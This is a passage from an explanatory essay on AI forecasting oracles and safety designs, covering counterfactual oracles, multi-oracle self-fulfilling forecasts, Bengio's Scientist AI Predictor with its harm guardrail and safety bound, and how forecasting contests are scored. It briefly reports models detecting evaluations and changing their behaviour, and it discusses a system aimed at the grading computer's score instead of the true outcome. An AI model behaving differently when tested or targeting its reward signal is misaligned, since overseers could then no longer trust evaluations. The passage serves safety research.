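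*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. A model might likewise recognise a separate batch of test questions as a test, so such a batch is a poor substitute for a properly random draw made after the model answers. The research doesn't imply that a model could predict that draw.

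Even with a perfect draw, training may not produce the intended system. A discussion under Wei Dai's post compares a system that tries to make its answer match the outcome with one that tries to make the grading computer record a perfect score. As long as neither can tamper with the grading, the two behave identically in training, so their scores don't show which one training has produced. Wei Dai therefore considers it misleading to call the design safe.

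### Other forecasters

Consistency is harder to satisfy than exchangeability or positivity. Hiding one answer doesn't create a world without forecasts, because people still have the system's earlier answers and other systems' forecasts.

Suppose two firms ask their own oracles the same 10,000 questions, and each independently hides a random 1% of the forecasts. Reading either firm's forecast is enough to make people take precautions. When the first firm hides its 100 forecasts, people still read the other firm's forecast on about 99 of those questions. The first firm's oracle therefore learns a risk of 10.2%, almost the same as if it had trained on questions where people read its forecasts. Both forecasts stay hidden on only about one of the 10,000 questions, but they would stay hidden on 100 if the firms used the same random draw to choose which forecasts to hide.

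*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, describes how self-fulfilling forecasts can return when two predictors each ignore only their own influence. In its example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. If each keeps adjusting its answer to the other's, they can settle only on forecasts that come true when people believe them.

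A single organisation can cause the same problem if its staff still want an answer after an erasure and rephrase the question or put it to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the first oracle anticipates the second question, its best answer is $E[F\mid E_1]$, which allows for people reading the second answer. The operators wanted $E[F\mid E_1,E_2]$, the expected outcome with both answers hidden.

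People's expectations also affect what happens when nobody reads the prediction. Suppose a town relies on an oracle for flood warnings, and residents take silence as a sign that they are safe. On days when the oracle's answer is hidden, they may take fewer precautions than they would if the oracle had never existed. The outcomes on those days show what happens when a trusted system gives no warning, which could be worse than having no system.

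One response is to ask what would happen if the oracle did not exist. But Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would have a reason to build another one. A world where nobody could build one might be too different from ours to be useful. A forecast of such a world might still contain good safety research, but it would not produce good policies for delaying advanced AI. Nobody can randomly assign questions to a world without oracles, so developers would have no outcomes to train on, much as epidemic modellers had no data from a country where people ignored the virus.

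*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses to work out its answer. Users still get every answer, but the system gets no real data on what happens when one goes unread, so its forecasts are only as good as its model of how people would have behaved without seeing the answer.

### Scientist AI

A different approach is to build a predictor with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", which combines a model that generates explanations of the world with one that uses them to estimate probabilities. It would learn from a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the real world, and keep no memory between questions. The paper compares it to earlier designs for oracles.

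The July 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues centres on a "Predictor", which is meant to estimate the probabilities that follow from the fixed data and a broad set of starting assumptions. The developers would label most text in the data as a claim somebody made, so that the Predictor learns to estimate whether the claim is true instead of imitating the person who made it.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning developers can't reward or select a Predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. This rules out some ordinary practices, such as releasing several versions of a forecaster and keeping the one with the lowest error. In the bank example, developers would keep the version that caused the bank run, even if nobody had designed it to influence depositors.

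Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats publishing an answer $q$ as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(q)$, and compares it with publishing nothing. In the running example, it should give 30% for no forecast and 10% for a published one. Before publishing, a guardrail calculates how much the answer would change the log-odds of a specified harm $H$:

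$$\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid \mathrm{do}(q))-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no forecast}))$$

If publishing an answer would raise the log-odds of the outcome by a chosen limit or more, the system withholds it. A warning that cuts a risk from 30% to 10% lowers the log-odds by 1.35, so the system can publish it. A forecast that raises a risk from 10% to 30% increases them by 1.35, so any limit up to that value would block it. The rule is suitable only where withholding an answer is safe, which isn't the case for a hospital alarm.

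The system must also decide which number to publish. Bengio and colleagues want a fixed point, a forecast that is still right after people react to it. In the bank example, both 20% and 95% are fixed points. The software around the Predictor would choose between them using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. People may trust the forecast less because values can influence it. Fybish and Susnjak cite the same worry from Khosrowi, who also argues that simply counteracting a forecast's influence could give up real benefits.

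Sometimes no fixed point exists, and Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing a forecast that comes close. That could leave people at a risk they would otherwise have reduced. Suppose people take precautions only if the forecast is above 20%, and precautions lower the risk from 30% to 10%. The forecast with the smallest mismatch is exactly 20%, so nobody takes precautions and the risk stays at 30%. Publishing both conditional risks, 30% without precautions and 10% with them, would be better.

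### How strong is the case for it?

Consequence-invariant training removes a reason for the Predictor to manipulate people, but it doesn't teach the Predictor how they will react to its answers. The proposal doesn't include randomly hiding answers, so the Predictor would have to infer their effects from past data. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial examples of forecasts that change outcomes. They also assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. Lucas's argument about economic policy is a reason for caution, because past data may not show how people would respond to an AI forecaster that almost everyone trusts.

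Their main safety result says that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. Tests could show $R$ is too large, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests alone couldn't show it is small.

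They argue that it should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 dangerous messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They call this only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real models' errors are often far from independent. For example, one mistaken pattern in the pneumonia model lowered the risk score of every asthmatic patient.

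The result covers only misalignment in the Predictor itself, not misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data. It also covers only a single Predictor, whereas interactions between several systems undermined the counterfactual oracle. The paper sets out requirements for labelling the data but doesn't provide a complete labelling method.

Other researchers doubt that the design would work as a guardrail for more dangerous systems. According to the 2025 proposal, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted AI. One answer is that a Predictor only assigns probabilities, so something else still has to propose plans. The same paper argues from its mathematical results that a guardrail that filters prompts can't reliably block every harmful one.

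Companies may also prefer systems that act on their own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects that economic pressure to reduce human oversight will push developers towards autonomous agents, even if non-agentic AI could perform as well. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable to Scientist AI but treats it as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

### What should a forecast tell its readers?

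AI forecasts are now good enough that people are likely to act on them. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), no AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, until September, when AI systems took the top two places.

Forecasting contests compare forecasts with what happened, which is a fair test when nobody acts on them. It becomes misleading once people do. In the running example, where reading the forecast cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, the average squared errors are:

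| Forecast | If people read it | If it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

A contest that scored forecasts after people had read them would favour the forecaster who says 10%, although the 30% figure is the useful warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that when we ask an oracle about future dangers, we want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true. Published forecasts can also be highly accurate and still do harm, as in the bank example.

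A forecaster should therefore state whether a probability assumes that people will read the forecast and act on it. Developers should record which forecasts people saw before the outcome. Otherwise, later training data will mix seen and unseen forecasts, and retraining on them could repeat the cycle that Liley and colleagues found in medical scores.

Even a correct forecast of what would happen if nobody read it may not be enough for a reader to decide what to do. Suppose a hospital has a 30% chance of running out of beds if nobody reads the forecast. The manager can't tell from that figure whether to cancel operations, open another ward or send some patients home earlier. Like a judge deciding on bail, the manager needs to know the risk under each option, and estimating it may require an experiment.

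Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an experiment of this kind for a second design, an oracle that chooses from a short list of safe answers that people do read. A funder deciding which research project to support can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. But researchers who know that the oracle picked their project may work harder or find it easier to attract staff, so part of the difference could come from the recommendation itself.
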